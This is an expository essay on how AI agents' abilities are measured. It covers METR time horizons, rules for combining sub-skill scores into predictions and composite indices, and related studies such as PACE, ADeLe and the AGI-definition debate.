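A time horizon makes sense only if the time a task takes people indicates how hard it is for an AI agent. This is true on average, but individual tasks vary a great deal. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If length determined difficulty, it should have succeeded about half the time on nearly all of them. Evidently, difficulty also depends on something besides length, which the time horizon averages over.

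Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used METR's results for 26 AI models to examine how a task's difficulty relates to its length. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this assumption with a flexible curve and gave each task its own difficulty, which depends partly on its length and partly on other factors. Difficulty rose steadily with length over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes.

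Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian's results undermine the idea that equal multiples of the horizon are equal gains in ability. Their curve also predicted withheld results better than METR's formula did. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, and they find that the time a task takes humans is a good guide to its difficulty overall.

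The human times are uncertain too. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable measurement and relied on an expert's estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler, recalculated the horizons under different assumptions about these times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But if the recorded times are all too long or all too short by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon is wrong by a factor of 2.3, so a 12-hour horizon could be about 5 hours or about 28. The trend is more reliable than any single horizon, unless METR's testers were systematically more skilled on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

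None of this shows that the horizon measures something distinct from general ability. It correlates closely with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Some correlation is expected because both rise with time, but a measure of a separate ability should still depart from the general index somewhere. Researchers could look for such departures among models released at about the same time. The comparison is complicated by METR's choice of a suitable scaffold for each model after a trial on a small set of tasks, which means the horizon measures the model and scaffold together.

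The time horizon is also little help in predicting how well a model handles refunds, even though an employee might need only five minutes for one, far less than the horizon of any leading model. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and few resemble a conversation with a customer who leaves out the order number and then changes her mind. METR expects horizons to differ between kinds of work by several orders of magnitude.

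## Can success on a whole task be explained by the abilities it requires?

Since a time horizon is little help in predicting how well an agent handles refunds, an engineer might try to predict this from the agent's sub-scores. If the agent understands 95% of requests, chooses the right tool 95% of the time and so on, the share of refunds it should complete depends on how these abilities combine. Comparing the prediction with the agent's actual results also tests the engineer's list of sub-abilities, because a complete list with a good test for each ability should predict the result of the whole task.

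### Two rules of combination

In a conjunctive task, every part has to succeed. If failures are independent, the probability of completing the task is

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ, or for short P = Πpᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that part i succeeds. A refund is mostly like this, because perfect knowledge of the refund policy is no use if the agent enters the wrong order number. The product shrinks quickly. An agent that gets each of 20 steps right 95% of the time completes only 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of its tasks. At 99% per step it completes 82%.

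In a compensatory task, strength in one part can offset weakness in another. The usual formula puts a weighted sum inside the logistic curve:

P = σ(Σwᵢaᵢ − b)

Here aᵢ is the agent's level on ability i, wᵢ is how much the task depends on that ability, and b is the task's difficulty. Answering customers' questions about products may be compensatory, since an agent that knows the catalogue well needs less skill at searching it.

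The two rules can give similar predictions for one agent and very different predictions for another. Suppose a task depends equally on reasoning and tool use, with both weights at 1 and b at 2. One agent has an ability of 1 in each, and another has 3 in reasoning and −1 in tool use. The compensatory rule gives both agents a 50% chance of success. If both parts must succeed, and each succeeds with probability σ(aᵢ), the balanced agent has a 53% chance and the lopsided one only 26%. Researchers therefore need lopsided agents to tell which rule is right, but these are scarce because models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others.

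The choice of rule also affects what the engineer should work on. If three parts succeed 90%, 90% and 50% of the time and all are necessary, the agent completes 41% of its tasks. Improving the weakest part by ten points would raise this to 49%, while improving one of the others by ten points would raise it only to 45%. Under the compensatory rule, the best part to improve is the one with the largest weight, even if the agent is already good at it.

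### Recovery and correlated failures

The product assumes that an agent never repairs a mistake. Suppose instead that it notices 80% of its errors and retries once, with the usual 95% chance of success. Each step then goes right with probability

0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.988

and 0.988²⁰ is 0.79. The agent completes more than twice as many tasks although it is no better at any step on the first attempt. Recovery therefore belongs on the list of sub-abilities. An engineer who tested the 20 steps one at a time and multiplied the results would predict 36% for an agent that in fact completes 79%. Some steps allow no second attempt, of course. If one of the 20 is a payment that the shop can't take back, the figure is 76%.

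These figures also assume independent failures, but some refunds are harder than others, so errors cluster. An agent might make no errors on half of its refunds and get each step right 90% of the time on the other half. Its average accuracy would be 95% per step, but without any recovery it would complete 56% of refunds, not 36%, because several errors in the same run spoil only one refund. With the same average accuracy, it would complete 95% of refunds if all its errors fell in the same 5% of runs, and none if every run contained exactly one error. An average accuracy of 95% per step is therefore compatible with any completion rate from 0% to 95%.

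Correlated errors can also make recovery less effective. An agent that has misread the refund policy will probably misread it again on a retry. If only half of its retries work, each step succeeds 97% of the time and the agent completes 54% of its tasks.

### Two easy tasks at once

Multiplying sub-scores can fail badly even with only two parts. Xu, Shi and Liang (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Have Compositional Ability?*, gave models worked examples of simple rules, such as capitalising a word after an asterisk or swapping two words in parentheses. The models then had to deal with an input that called for both rules. These are the results for Llama 2 70B, an open model from 2023:

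| Pair of tasks | Each alone | Product | Both together | Both, after examples of the combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalise words; swap two words | 100%, 100% | 100% | 37% | 100% |
| Add numbers written as words; capitalise words | 99%, 99% | 98% | 44% | 100% |
| Capitalise a word; add one to a number | 99%, 100% | 99% | 97% | 100% |
| Find a remainder; add two numbers plus one | 43%, 90% | 39% | 1% | 12% |

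The product predicted accuracy well when the rules applied to separate parts of the input, as in "684 cat", which should become "685 CAT". It was far off in the three cases where the model had to apply one rule to the result of the other. In two of them, examples of the combination raised accuracy to 100%, so the model could combine the rules but had not worked out how from the separate examples. This failure may be partly due to the test, since a person who had seen each rule only by itself might also wonder whether to apply both. In the third case, which involved remainders, examples of the combination hardly helped.

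The experiment shows that perfect scores on two separate abilities don't guarantee success on a task that requires both. Its percentages are only of historical interest, because Llama 2 is far behind current models.

### Carrying out a plan

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied much longer tasks. They separated planning (deciding what steps to take) from execution (carrying them out). To test execution alone, they gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. In every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the total. Because the researchers supplied both the plan and the knowledge, lacking either could not explain a wrong answer.

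Seven open models did this without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect in the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. With a constant accuracy of p per step, the success rate falls to 50% after

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

steps, which is about 14 steps at 95% and 69 at 99%. Once accuracy is high, halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task that a model can complete. Small gains on short tests are therefore compatible with the rapid growth in METR's time horizon.

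Sinha and colleagues then tested the parts separately. The models were almost perfect at looking up numbers and at adding two numbers, even over long runs. When they were given the numbers and only had to keep a running total, their accuracy declined slowly. It declined faster when they also had to look the numbers up. An engineer who had tested only lookup and addition would have predicted near-perfect results, because neither test requires keeping track of a changing total. Adding a test of that ability would apparently explain only part of the shortfall, since looking up numbers while keeping the total was harder than doing either alone.

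The errors were not independent either. Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns to vary the share of wrong totals, and the models' accuracy at turn 100 fell as that share rose. Much larger models, such as DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect after a record without errors but still did worse after one with many. This makes recovery harder, because the agent becomes less reliable just after a mistake, but it doesn't reduce the chance of a flawless run, which contains no earlier errors. It also biases the engineer's prediction. Average accuracy over all steps includes the less accurate steps that follow a mistake, so multiplying that average by itself once for each step underestimates how often the agent completes a task without errors.

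Qwen models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier total was wrong. Asking models to recheck their earlier answers worked less well. It helped the Gemma models at first, but the extra text soon filled their context window. The Qwen reasoning models hardly improved, and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking. An engineer would therefore have to measure the 80% detection rate in the refund example rather than assume it.

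In a final test, three models from 2025 received many words in a single turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 of them with at least 80% accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 could manage 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would make about one error in 9,800 steps, Claude one in 1,900 and Gemini one in 540. A test of 100 single steps would probably give all three a perfect score, although GPT-5 can finish a task about 18 times as long as Gemini can.

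Sinha and colleagues warn that improving on their task is necessary but not sufficient for doing well on real tasks. Real tasks often have several good plans, and the number and difficulty of the steps depend on which plan the agent chooses. Their scoring also gave models no credit for correcting earlier mistakes.

### Simulating the whole from its parts

In their block-building experiments, Everitt and colleagues simulated the whole task from each model's results on the parts, instead of using a product or a weighted sum. For the two-block tower, they took the true heights of the blocks in a real run, added to each a randomly chosen error from the model's separate measuring test, and picked the two blocks that then looked tallest. The prediction was the average true height of these towers over 10,000 repetitions.

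An advantage of a simulation is that errors count only when they affect the result. Estimating a 7.8 cm block at 8.2 cm does no harm if the other blocks are 9 and 10 cm tall, but a strict product would count the bad estimate as a failure of the whole task.

Another task was to divide the blocks between two towers of nearly equal height. Everitt and colleagues separately tested how many arrangements a model could think of, how accurately it calculated their heights and whether it picked the best one. In a harder version, the model also had to build the towers while the environment replaced about a fifth of the model's actions with random ones and added irrelevant Wikipedia passages to about a fifth of its own updates. The most difficult task combined all of this with measuring. Each model attempted each task 30 times with three, four and five blocks.

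Several models did as well as predicted when they knew the heights and only had to choose an arrangement. Models fell furthest short when they had to gather information by measuring. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to their predicted performance overall.

To test whether long conversations were the cause, the researchers had the Gemini models do the sub-tasks one after another in a single conversation and then build the towers. The models usually did better this way than when they received the whole task at once, although the conversation was at least as long. Gemini 1.5 Flash was an exception in some settings. Mostly, then, the models could measure carefully in a long conversation when told to, but didn't do so unprompted.

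The predictions assume that the model sees how the parts fit together and does its best on the separate tests. The researchers had to nudge the models to consider that their first arrangement might not be the best. If a model is careless on the separate tests too, the prediction will be too low and will hide part of the model's shortfall on the whole task.

### Predicting agentic scores from ordinary questions

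Prediction can also succeed without explaining how the parts combine. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) searched nearly 60,000 questions from 19 non-agentic benchmarks for 100 that would predict a model's score on an agentic benchmark. It favoured questions on which models' results correlated with their agentic scores, and questions that captured the main differences between models. The predicted score is a weighted sum of a model's results on the chosen questions.

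The data covered 14 models, all tested in the same scaffold. Song and colleagues left out one model at a time, chose the questions and weights using the other 13, and predicted the left-out model's score.

| Agentic benchmark | What the agent does | Average error (points) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Answers questions by browsing and using tools | 5.77 | 0.79 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs software | 2.09 | 0.67 |
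| SWE-bench Multimodal | Repairs software using screenshots and diagrams | 2.23 | 0.89 |
| SWT-Bench | Writes tests that expose bugs | 5.12 | 0.89 |

The average error was 3.80 points, and given two models, the method picked the better one 84% of the time. Running the 100 questions costs less than 1% of the price of a full run of SWE-bench Verified, which is about $600 with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The prediction error on SWE-bench Verified is small at least partly because the models' scores are close together. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was only 0.61, so the predictions account for at most 37% of the variation in actual scores.

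The questions that PACE selected also make a strange explanation of success on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark involves only text and code, but 65 of the 100 questions selected for it test image understanding and just 7 test writing code. Song and colleagues explain that nearly all of the 14 models write code well, so questions about code hardly distinguish them, while hard visual questions do. Visual questions can therefore help predict scores, but nobody would expect practice at visual puzzles to make an agent better at repairing software. If a general factor makes most scores rise together, almost any question that separates strong models from weak ones will help predict agentic scores.

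PACE is therefore useful for deciding which models are worth an expensive agentic test, but an engineer couldn't use it to find out why an agent fails. Song and colleagues acknowledge that PACE may also become less accurate for models unlike the original 14, so its questions and weights need regular updating.

### Rating what each task demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) uses a method called ADeLe ("AI evaluation with Demand Levels") to try to predict results in a way that also explains them. ADeLe rates how much of each ability a question requires, then estimates how much of each a model has on the same scales.

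There are 18 scales, each from 0 to "5+". Eleven cover general abilities such as attention, logical reasoning and recognising the limits of one's own knowledge, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. A further rating records how hard the answer is to guess. A puzzle about what somebody falsely believes might get a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for working with quantities. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on these scales.

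A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. The calculation uses only questions that make no higher demand on any other scale. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, had an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences. Unlike a score from factor analysis, this figure doesn't depend on which other models the researchers tested. Adding many copies of the hardest questions to the test would lower the model's average accuracy but leave its ability unchanged.

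Comparing abilities with demands suggests where a model will fail, but predicting its probability of success also requires a rule for combining the comparisons. Suppose a complicated refund demands level 4 in reasoning about policy, 2 in tool use and 3 in memory, and the agent's abilities are 3, 5 and 4. Applying the logistic curve to each difference gives probabilities of 0.27, 0.95 and 0.73. Their product is 0.19 and their average is 0.65, so whether the engineer expects failure or success depends on the rule used.

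Zhou and colleagues compared such rules for 15 models, using the AUC to measure accuracy. A simple average of the probabilities reached 0.741 and a geometric mean 0.738. The geometric mean ranks questions in the same order as the product, and the AUC depends only on order, so this in effect compares a compensatory rule with a conjunctive one. A formula in between did best, with 0.757. The comparison is not clean, though, because the formula includes a term for the chance of guessing. That term is zero for a question that nobody could guess, so a strict product would predict certain failure on any such question.

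More flexible methods predicted better. For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, a combination of many decision trees, to predict from a question's ratings whether the model would answer it correctly. They tested the predictions on new questions from familiar tasks, on unfamiliar tasks and on entire benchmarks they had left out of training.

| Prediction based on | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
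|---|---|---|---|
| All ratings, random forest | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Six of the ratings, random forest | 0.838 | 0.812 | 0.735 |
| All ratings, weighted sum in a logistic curve | 0.801 | 0.781 | 0.710 |
| The question's text, fine-tuned Llama model | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |

The ratings were most useful on new benchmarks, where the fine-tuned Llama model did considerably worse than the random forest. The weighted sum did worse than the random forest everywhere, so abilities don't simply offset one another in fixed proportions. Decision trees can represent conjunctive tasks, where lacking one ability is enough for failure, but they can also represent many other patterns, so the random forest's advantage doesn't prove that these tasks are conjunctive.

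The scale for time is closely related to the conjunctive rule. Zhou and colleagues point out that a question with ten easy additions is harder than one with a single addition, even though both require the same level of quantitative reasoning. A model that gets 99% of single additions right would get all ten right about 90% of the time. ADeLe attributes the added difficulty to length rather than to a greater demand for arithmetic. That seems right, but it doesn't identify which ability an agent needs to stay accurate for longer.

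One objection is that experts chose the scales from theories of human and animal cognition, and a language model, GPT-4o, applied them. Its ratings were fairly consistent with human judgment. Five people rated a sample of the questions and then agreed on consensus ratings, which correlated with GPT-4o's at between 0.75 and 0.94, depending on the scale. But the people and GPT-4o could both be wrong about what makes a question hard for a language model. GPT-4o may also tend to give a difficult question high ratings on several scales.

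In a 2026 note, the ADeLe Team replies that the initial choice of scales matters little, as long as researchers use real results to check which scales help with prediction. It adds that factor analysis also has a limitation, because an ability that all models share equally produces no differences between them and so can't appear as a factor. The point about factor analysis is good, but predictive success is a weaker defence of the scales. Six of the ratings predicted nearly as well as the full set, so the results don't show that models have 18 distinct abilities. And if quite different lists would predict equally well, prediction can't establish which list describes the models correctly.

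ADeLe has not been shown to work for agents either. Its questions are all text, and few require interaction. The demands of a refund task would also be harder to rate in advance, because they depend partly on what the agent does. An agent that looks up the same order five times has more to keep track of than one that looks it up once.

### What a shortfall means

Suppose the sub-scores predict that an agent will complete 80% of refunds, but it completes 60%. The engineer may have measured the component abilities badly or left one out, or the agent may lack a separate ability to combine the others.

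Bad measurement is the easiest explanation to check, and small samples alone can produce large shortfalls. If the agent gets a step right in 95 of 100 trials, its true accuracy could plausibly be between 89% and 98%. Over 20 such steps, the predicted success rate ranges from about 9% to 64%. The separate tests may also be unrealistically easy, with shorter inputs or a reminder to be careful. Running the sub-tasks in one long conversation, as Everitt and colleagues did, is a good way to check for this.

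If the shortfall remains after better measurement, the engineer should look for an ability the tests left out. Recovery and keeping track of changes are strong candidates, since single-step tests seldom include them. Resistance to distraction may be another. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, an agent coped well when researchers rearranged its grid without making the task harder, but goal-like features irrelevant to the task affected its behaviour. Tests of planning and movement alone would not have predicted that. Adding a test for the suspected ability should shrink the shortfall, as the running total did in Sinha and colleagues' experiment.

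A separate ability to integrate the others is harder to establish, because "integration" can become a name for whatever the engineer hasn't explained. To count as an ability, it should predict something new. If the ability exists, agents with large shortfalls on refunds should also have large shortfalls on tasks made of different parts, such as planning a trip or repairing software. Everitt and colleagues have the best evidence of this kind. They found that models ranked in roughly the same order across four tasks. But all four tasks involved stacking blocks and shared many sub-tasks, and the models' carelessness about measuring could account for much of the pattern.

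What the engineer should do next depends on the explanation. Better tests would correct the prediction without improving the agent. If the agent can measure or check things properly but doesn't do so during a larger task, the scaffold could make each check a separate instruction, much as Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the sub-tasks one by one.

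## What happens when sub-scores are combined into one number?

Suppose a shop is choosing between two AI agents to handle refunds. Agent A scores 0.9 for understanding requests, 0.9 for using tools and 0.3 for recovering from mistakes, while agent B scores 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6. Neither agent scores higher on all three, so which has more agentic ability depends on how the shop combines the scores.

| Rule | Agent A | Agent B | View of the ability |
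|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.70 | 0.67 | A strength makes up for an equally large weakness |
| Geometric mean | 0.62 | 0.66 | Weaknesses count for more, and a single zero makes the total zero |
| Harmonic mean | 0.54 | 0.66 | Weaknesses count for more still |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.60 | Only the weakest part counts |

The agents and their scores are the same in every row, so the rule for combining scores is part of what "agentic ability" means. A definition that lists the parts of a composite construct without saying how they combine is incomplete.

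Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, treats these rules as members of one family:

M = ((1/n) × Σsᵢᵖ)^(1/p)

Here the sᵢ are the n sub-scores, and p determines how much a high sub-score can make up for a low one. The formula gives the arithmetic mean at p = 1 and the harmonic mean at p = −1. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the lowest sub-score as p approaches −∞. Agents A and B tie at p ≈ 0.5, so even a mild penalty for unevenness puts B ahead.

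If the engineer knows how the parts work together, all of these rules may be wrong. Suppose the recovery score is the share of its mistakes that an agent repairs, and that a refund requires both understanding the request and using the tools correctly. Agent A gets each of these two steps right, either at first or after a repair, with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.93, so it completes 0.93², or 86%, of refunds. For agent B the probability is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.88, so it completes 77%. Three of the four rules rank B higher, but A is better at the job because it makes fewer mistakes and so has less need to repair them.

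The Human Development Index, which combines national measures of health, education and income, is a precedent for changing the rule. In 2010 the United Nations Development Programme replaced the index's arithmetic mean with a geometric one, so that a country could no longer fully offset a poor result in one area with a good result in another. The economist Martin Ravallion objected that the new formula put a very low implicit money value on an extra year of life in the poorest countries. This happens because a geometric mean makes a small gain in a low score worth as much as a large gain in a high one. For agent A, 0.01 more in recovery is worth about the same as 0.03 more in tool use. Likewise, in a country with very low income, a small rise in income can offset a substantial loss of life expectancy.

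### Weights and units

With an arithmetic mean, the engineer still has to decide how much each part counts. Even equal weights depend on how somebody has divided the ability into parts. If the engineer splits tool use into choosing a tool and filling in its details, and each agent scores the same on both halves as it did on the whole, A's lead grows from 0.03 to 0.075 even though neither agent has changed.

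Experts can set weights according to what the work requires, although they may disagree. Weights can also favor tests with low average scores, as in AgentBench, which divides each score by the average for that test. If the engineer does this using the average of A's and B's scores on each test, the totals become 0.97 for A and 1.03 for B, so B ranks higher.

Statistical weights come from the data. Principal component analysis, for example, gives the most weight to tests that correlate with many others. This makes sense in a reflective model, where those tests are probably the best indicators of the shared ability. It can work badly in a formative model, because a sub-ability unrelated to the rest gets the least weight even if the job depends on it.

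The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), from the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, treats weights as value judgements whichever method produces them. It also covers normalisation, which puts scores on a common scale before they are added. A common method rescales each score to (x − lowest) / (highest − lowest), using the lowest and highest scores among all agents. Suppose agents' scores range from 0 to 1 on the first two tests, but only from 0.2 to 0.7 on recovery. The recovery scores of A and B become 0.2 and 0.8, and their means become 0.67 and 0.73. Normalisation has doubled the effect of recovery on the total and reversed the ranking, even though the three stated weights are still equal.

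The handbook therefore recommends a sensitivity analysis, in which analysts vary such choices and see how much the results change. With the original scores and an arithmetic mean, B leads whenever recovery has more than 40% of the total weight. If every possible set of three weights is equally likely, A leads 64% of the time and B leads 36%. Telling the shop this would be more useful than telling it that A scored 0.70 and B scored 0.67.

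### Rankings that depend on other agents

The engineer could avoid the problem of units by averaging ranks instead of scores. Agent A comes first on two tests and second on the other, so its average rank is 1.33, while B's is 1.67. Suppose the shop also tests agents C and D, which score 0.5 and 0.4 respectively on every test. A drops to fourth place in recovery, and its average rank becomes 2. B's is still 1.67, so B now ranks ahead of A because the shop added two agents that are worse than B on every test.

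*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt, 2024) connects this problem to voting theory by treating models as candidates and tasks as voters. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more candidates, no method of combining rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. One is that the order of two candidates should not depend on a third.

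Zhang and Hardt examined seven benchmarks that combine scores and eleven that combine rankings. The more a benchmark's tasks differed in how they ranked models, the more its overall ranking shifted after changes that should not matter. In the example, if A had beaten B on all three tests, no additional agent could have reversed their average ranks, but two of the tests would have been unnecessary for choosing between them. For a composite measure of agentic ability, this means that the sub-abilities most worth testing separately are also the ones that make the total unstable.

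### All-or-nothing scoring and partial credit

Benchmark authors also combine results within a single task when they check several things about it. Under all-pass scoring, an attempt succeeds only if it passes every check, while under partial credit, its score is the share of checks it passes. Krsteski and colleagues had the individual check results for three benchmarks in their Messier corpus, so they could rescore the same attempts under different rules.

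| Benchmark | Agents | Passed all checks | Average share of checks passed | Passed at least half | Rank correlation, all-pass and partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarveyAI-Lab (legal work) | 5 | 0.17% | 29.3% | 30.3% | 0.975 |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 7 | 80.0% | 89.2% | 98.5% | 1.000 |
| TheAgentCompany (office work) | 18 | 15.1% | 34.0% | 35.2% | 0.986 |

The rule for combining sub-scores greatly changes the apparent level of ability. On HarveyAI-Lab, 8.2% of attempts failed despite passing at least 80% of the checks. These near misses were almost fifty times as common as successes. A lawyer who will revise the draft anyway may find a near miss valuable. Partial credit is harder to defend for a refund, because an agent can read the policy, find the order and inform the customer but still pay the wrong person.

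All-pass results also depend on how many checks each task has, so splitting each check in two could make agents look much worse. HarveyAI-Lab has between 23 and 194 checks per task, each carried out by a language model. If an agent passed each check 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass all 23 about 31% of the time and all 194 about 0.005% of the time.

Whether an agent meets a threshold also depends on the scoring rule. A shop that requires 95% success would reject the average agent on τ²-bench if success meant passing every check, but accept it if passing half the checks were enough. A regulation that sets a required success rate would therefore also have to specify the scoring rule.

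The order of the agents barely changes, but the evidence for this is thin. HarveyAI-Lab's correlation of 0.975 is based on only five agents and is what one tie and no reversals would produce. Each agent attempted each of the 1,000 tasks once, so a success rate of 0.17% means fewer than ten successes among all five. The tied agents may well have had none. The agents also ranged from GPT-5 to the much weaker GPT-5 nano and GPT-4o, so almost any sensible scoring rule would rank them similarly. The result for TheAgentCompany, with 18 agents, is better evidence. Krsteski and colleagues warn that the correlations describe only the runs they observed.

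Switching between all-pass scoring and partial credit could easily reverse the ranking of agents that fail in different ways. Suppose one agent completes 30% of tasks perfectly and passes no checks on the rest, while another passes 80% of the checks on every task but never all of them. The first agent scores higher under all-pass scoring (30% to 0%), and the second scores higher with partial credit (80% to 30%).

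### The agentic part of a public index

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes one of the best-known composites, the company's Intelligence Index. Version 5.0.1, current since November 2026, is a weighted arithmetic mean of nine benchmarks in four categories, each worth 25%.

| Category | Benchmark | What the model does | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Produces files for long office projects | 15% |
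| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Completes workflows across business apps | 5% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Answers questions about long documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes open-source software | 15% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Works at a command line | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Does scientific work at a command line | 15% |
| Science | CritPt v2 | Solves hard physics problems | 10% |
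| General | AA-Omniscience | Recalls facts without inventing any | 15% |
| General | HLE-Diamond | Answers very hard academic questions | 10% |

The Artificial Analysis index no longer has an agentic category. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis renamed the "Agents" category "Knowledge Work" and moved GDP.pdf into it, although models get no tools for that benchmark. The other two benchmarks in the category are agentic and make up 20% of the index. The agentic share is 60% if it also includes the coding benchmarks and Terminal-Bench-Science, which require models to act in an environment too.

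The old category changed quickly too. Its weight rose from 25% in January 2026 to 34% in June, when Artificial Analysis (2026) gave 20% to GDPval-AA v2, a test of professional work, and 14% to τ³-Banking. By October the company had removed both from the index. Replacing benchmarks keeps the index useful for comparing new models but changes what the number means. When version 4.0 came out, the top score fell from 73 to 50, according to the technology news site The Decoder, although the models had not become worse. Artificial Analysis now also publishes a Progress Index, which uses item response theory to compare models released years apart.

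The index mixes several combination rules. On AutomationBench-AA, an agent scores zero on a task if it breaks any prohibition, and otherwise scores the share of objectives it completed. GDP.pdf uses all-pass scoring. An agent therefore can't make up for a forbidden action within an AutomationBench-AA task, but because the index takes an arithmetic mean across benchmarks, it can make up for many forbidden actions by knowing more facts.

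AA-Briefcase shows how the choice of unit can act as a weight. Its results are Elo ratings, the system used in chess, calculated by comparing models in pairs. Artificial Analysis converts them to a scale from 0 to 1 with the formula (Elo − 500) / 2000. A gain of 100 Elo points adds 0.05 × 15, or 0.75 points, to the index, as much as a gain of 15 percentage points on AutomationBench-AA. If the company had divided by 1,000 instead, the same 100 points would add twice as much. The company freezes each model's Elo contribution when the model enters the index, so models added later can't shift it the way agents C and D shifted the average ranks.

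A second set of composites weights sub-scores by profession. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* bases the weights on how often a capability appears in a profession's work. AutomationBench-AA makes up 35% of the strategy and operations index and 5% of the legal index, so a 20-point lead on it adds seven points to the first and one to the second. These weights at least have a stated reason that can be disputed. A lawyer might object that how often a capability is used doesn't show how important it is, since a single invented court case can ruin a filing.

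### Ten equal parts of general intelligence

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated ...". It divides this into ten domains, taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, each worth 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scores 27% and GPT-5 57%. GPT-5 gets full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

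Hendrycks and colleagues weighted their ten domains equally "to prioritize breadth", but three of the domains concern memory, so memory counts for 30% of the score. If they had treated memory as one domain and weighted the resulting eight equally, GPT-5 would have scored 65%. The weights within domains are unequal. Planning is worth 1% of the total and speech recognition 4%, so a system that could not plan could still score 99%, and anyone who used the score to judge agents would miss a serious defect.

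Hendrycks and colleagues defend the weights by saying that they want to measure human-like cognition, not economic value, and that the score isn't a direct predictor of automation. Their domains also rest on more than a century of factor analysis of human test results, which is a good reason to test all ten. But that research shows which abilities vary separately among people, which doesn't determine how much each should count or whether AI systems' abilities divide in the same way.

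Fourati objects to the arithmetic mean because it lets high marks in mathematics make up for having no long-term memory, even though reasoning depends on working memory and learning depends on lasting storage. Fourati recalculates GPT-5's total using the generalized mean, in which a lower exponent p gives low scores more influence. The total is 58% with the arithmetic mean (p = 1), 16% with the geometric mean (p = 0), and rounds to 0% with the harmonic mean (p = −1). Fourati proposes averaging the results over all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%.

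These lower figures depend heavily on an arbitrary choice. One domain score is zero, which would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces that score with one millionth. Replacing it with 1% would have given a geometric mean of about 39% instead of 16%. Fourati also considers a hypothetical successor that matches GPT-5 except for scoring 30% on memory storage. Its arithmetic mean would be 61%, up only from 58%, but its geometric mean would be about 55%, up from 16%.

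Fourati notes that GPT-5's scores on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, 10% to 18%, are closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support for the lower figure, since there is no reason to expect percentages on two such different tests to match.

The best reply to Fourati is that Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as a score of 100%, which a system can reach only with full marks in every domain. All the rules give the same total in that case, so the choice of rule affects how close a system seems to be to AGI, but not whether it qualifies. The choice still matters a good deal to people who use the score to measure progress, because a system with an arithmetic mean of 90% might have no long-term memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues publish the ten domain scores next to the total, and Fourati acknowledges that they recognise such bottlenecks.

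### Whether equal gains are equal

Adding up scores assumes that a gain from 0.3 to 0.4 is as large as a gain from 0.8 to 0.9. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that no measure of AI capability justifies this assumption. Temperature in degrees Celsius is an interval scale, where each degree is the same amount of extra heat, but test scores are not. Somebody who gets six questions right out of ten is probably better at mathematics than somebody who gets four, but it would be absurd to call them 50% better.

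Lewis separates two steps, from the score to what the test measures and from there to what people care about. Even if the connection at each step is loose, the model with the higher score usually also ranks higher on what people care about. The size of the gap between two models is preserved only if both connections are extremely tight.

More sophisticated statistics do not solve the problem. The intervals in the Epoch Capabilities Index depend on the assumption that scores follow a logistic curve, but Lewis points out that a straight line with cut-off ends fits the data about equally well. The Rasch model, which assumes that all questions separate strong from weak models equally sharply, does produce an interval scale. But its unit is the log-odds of answering questions correctly, ln(p / (1 − p)), which may have no fixed relation to mathematical ability or anything else the questions are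 meant to test.

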